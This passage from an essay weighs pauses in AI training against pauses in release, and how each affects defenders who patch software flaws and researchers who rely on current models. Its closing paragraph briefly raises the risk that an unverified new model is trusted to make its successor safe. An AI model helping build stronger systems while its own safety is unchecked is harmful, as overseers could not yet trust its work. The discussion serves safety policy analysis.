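Most of these proposals combine slower development of general capabilities with faster work on protection. The 2023 letter, for example, called for both a pause and public funding for AI safety research. This combination applies differential technology development to AI, and it works only if protective work can continue while the most powerful models are delayed.

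Much of the defensive work can continue during a pause in training, because programmers could still use existing models to find and repair software flaws. A pause might even help them, because no stronger model would add to the backlog of repairs. The company with 400 flaws in the earlier example could clear its list within a year, and hospitals would have time to install the repairs.

If the leading companies paused for a year while developers of open-weight models continued, selected defenders would also lose the head start that limited release gives them. Defenders would be safer to the extent that they had fixed the flaws older models could find, but they would no longer be the first to search for flaws that a better model could uncover.

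Pausing the release of models weakens protection more immediately than pausing their training. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put new general releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Such a hold keeps a finished model from attackers, but also from most of the people who would use it to help design vaccines or repair software. Amodei's waiting period is much more selective because it bars a company from using a new model to build a more capable one, but lets doctors and security engineers use the model from the first day.

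Some protection will need models that do not exist yet. AI companies hope that future systems will do much of the research needed to make still more powerful systems safe, a plan that Lifland calls "nebulous". If the plan works, a long pause in training would delay the protection along with the danger. But a company following the plan would have to trust each new model to help make the next one safe before anyone had established that the new model was safe. The waiting period would give people two or three months to check.
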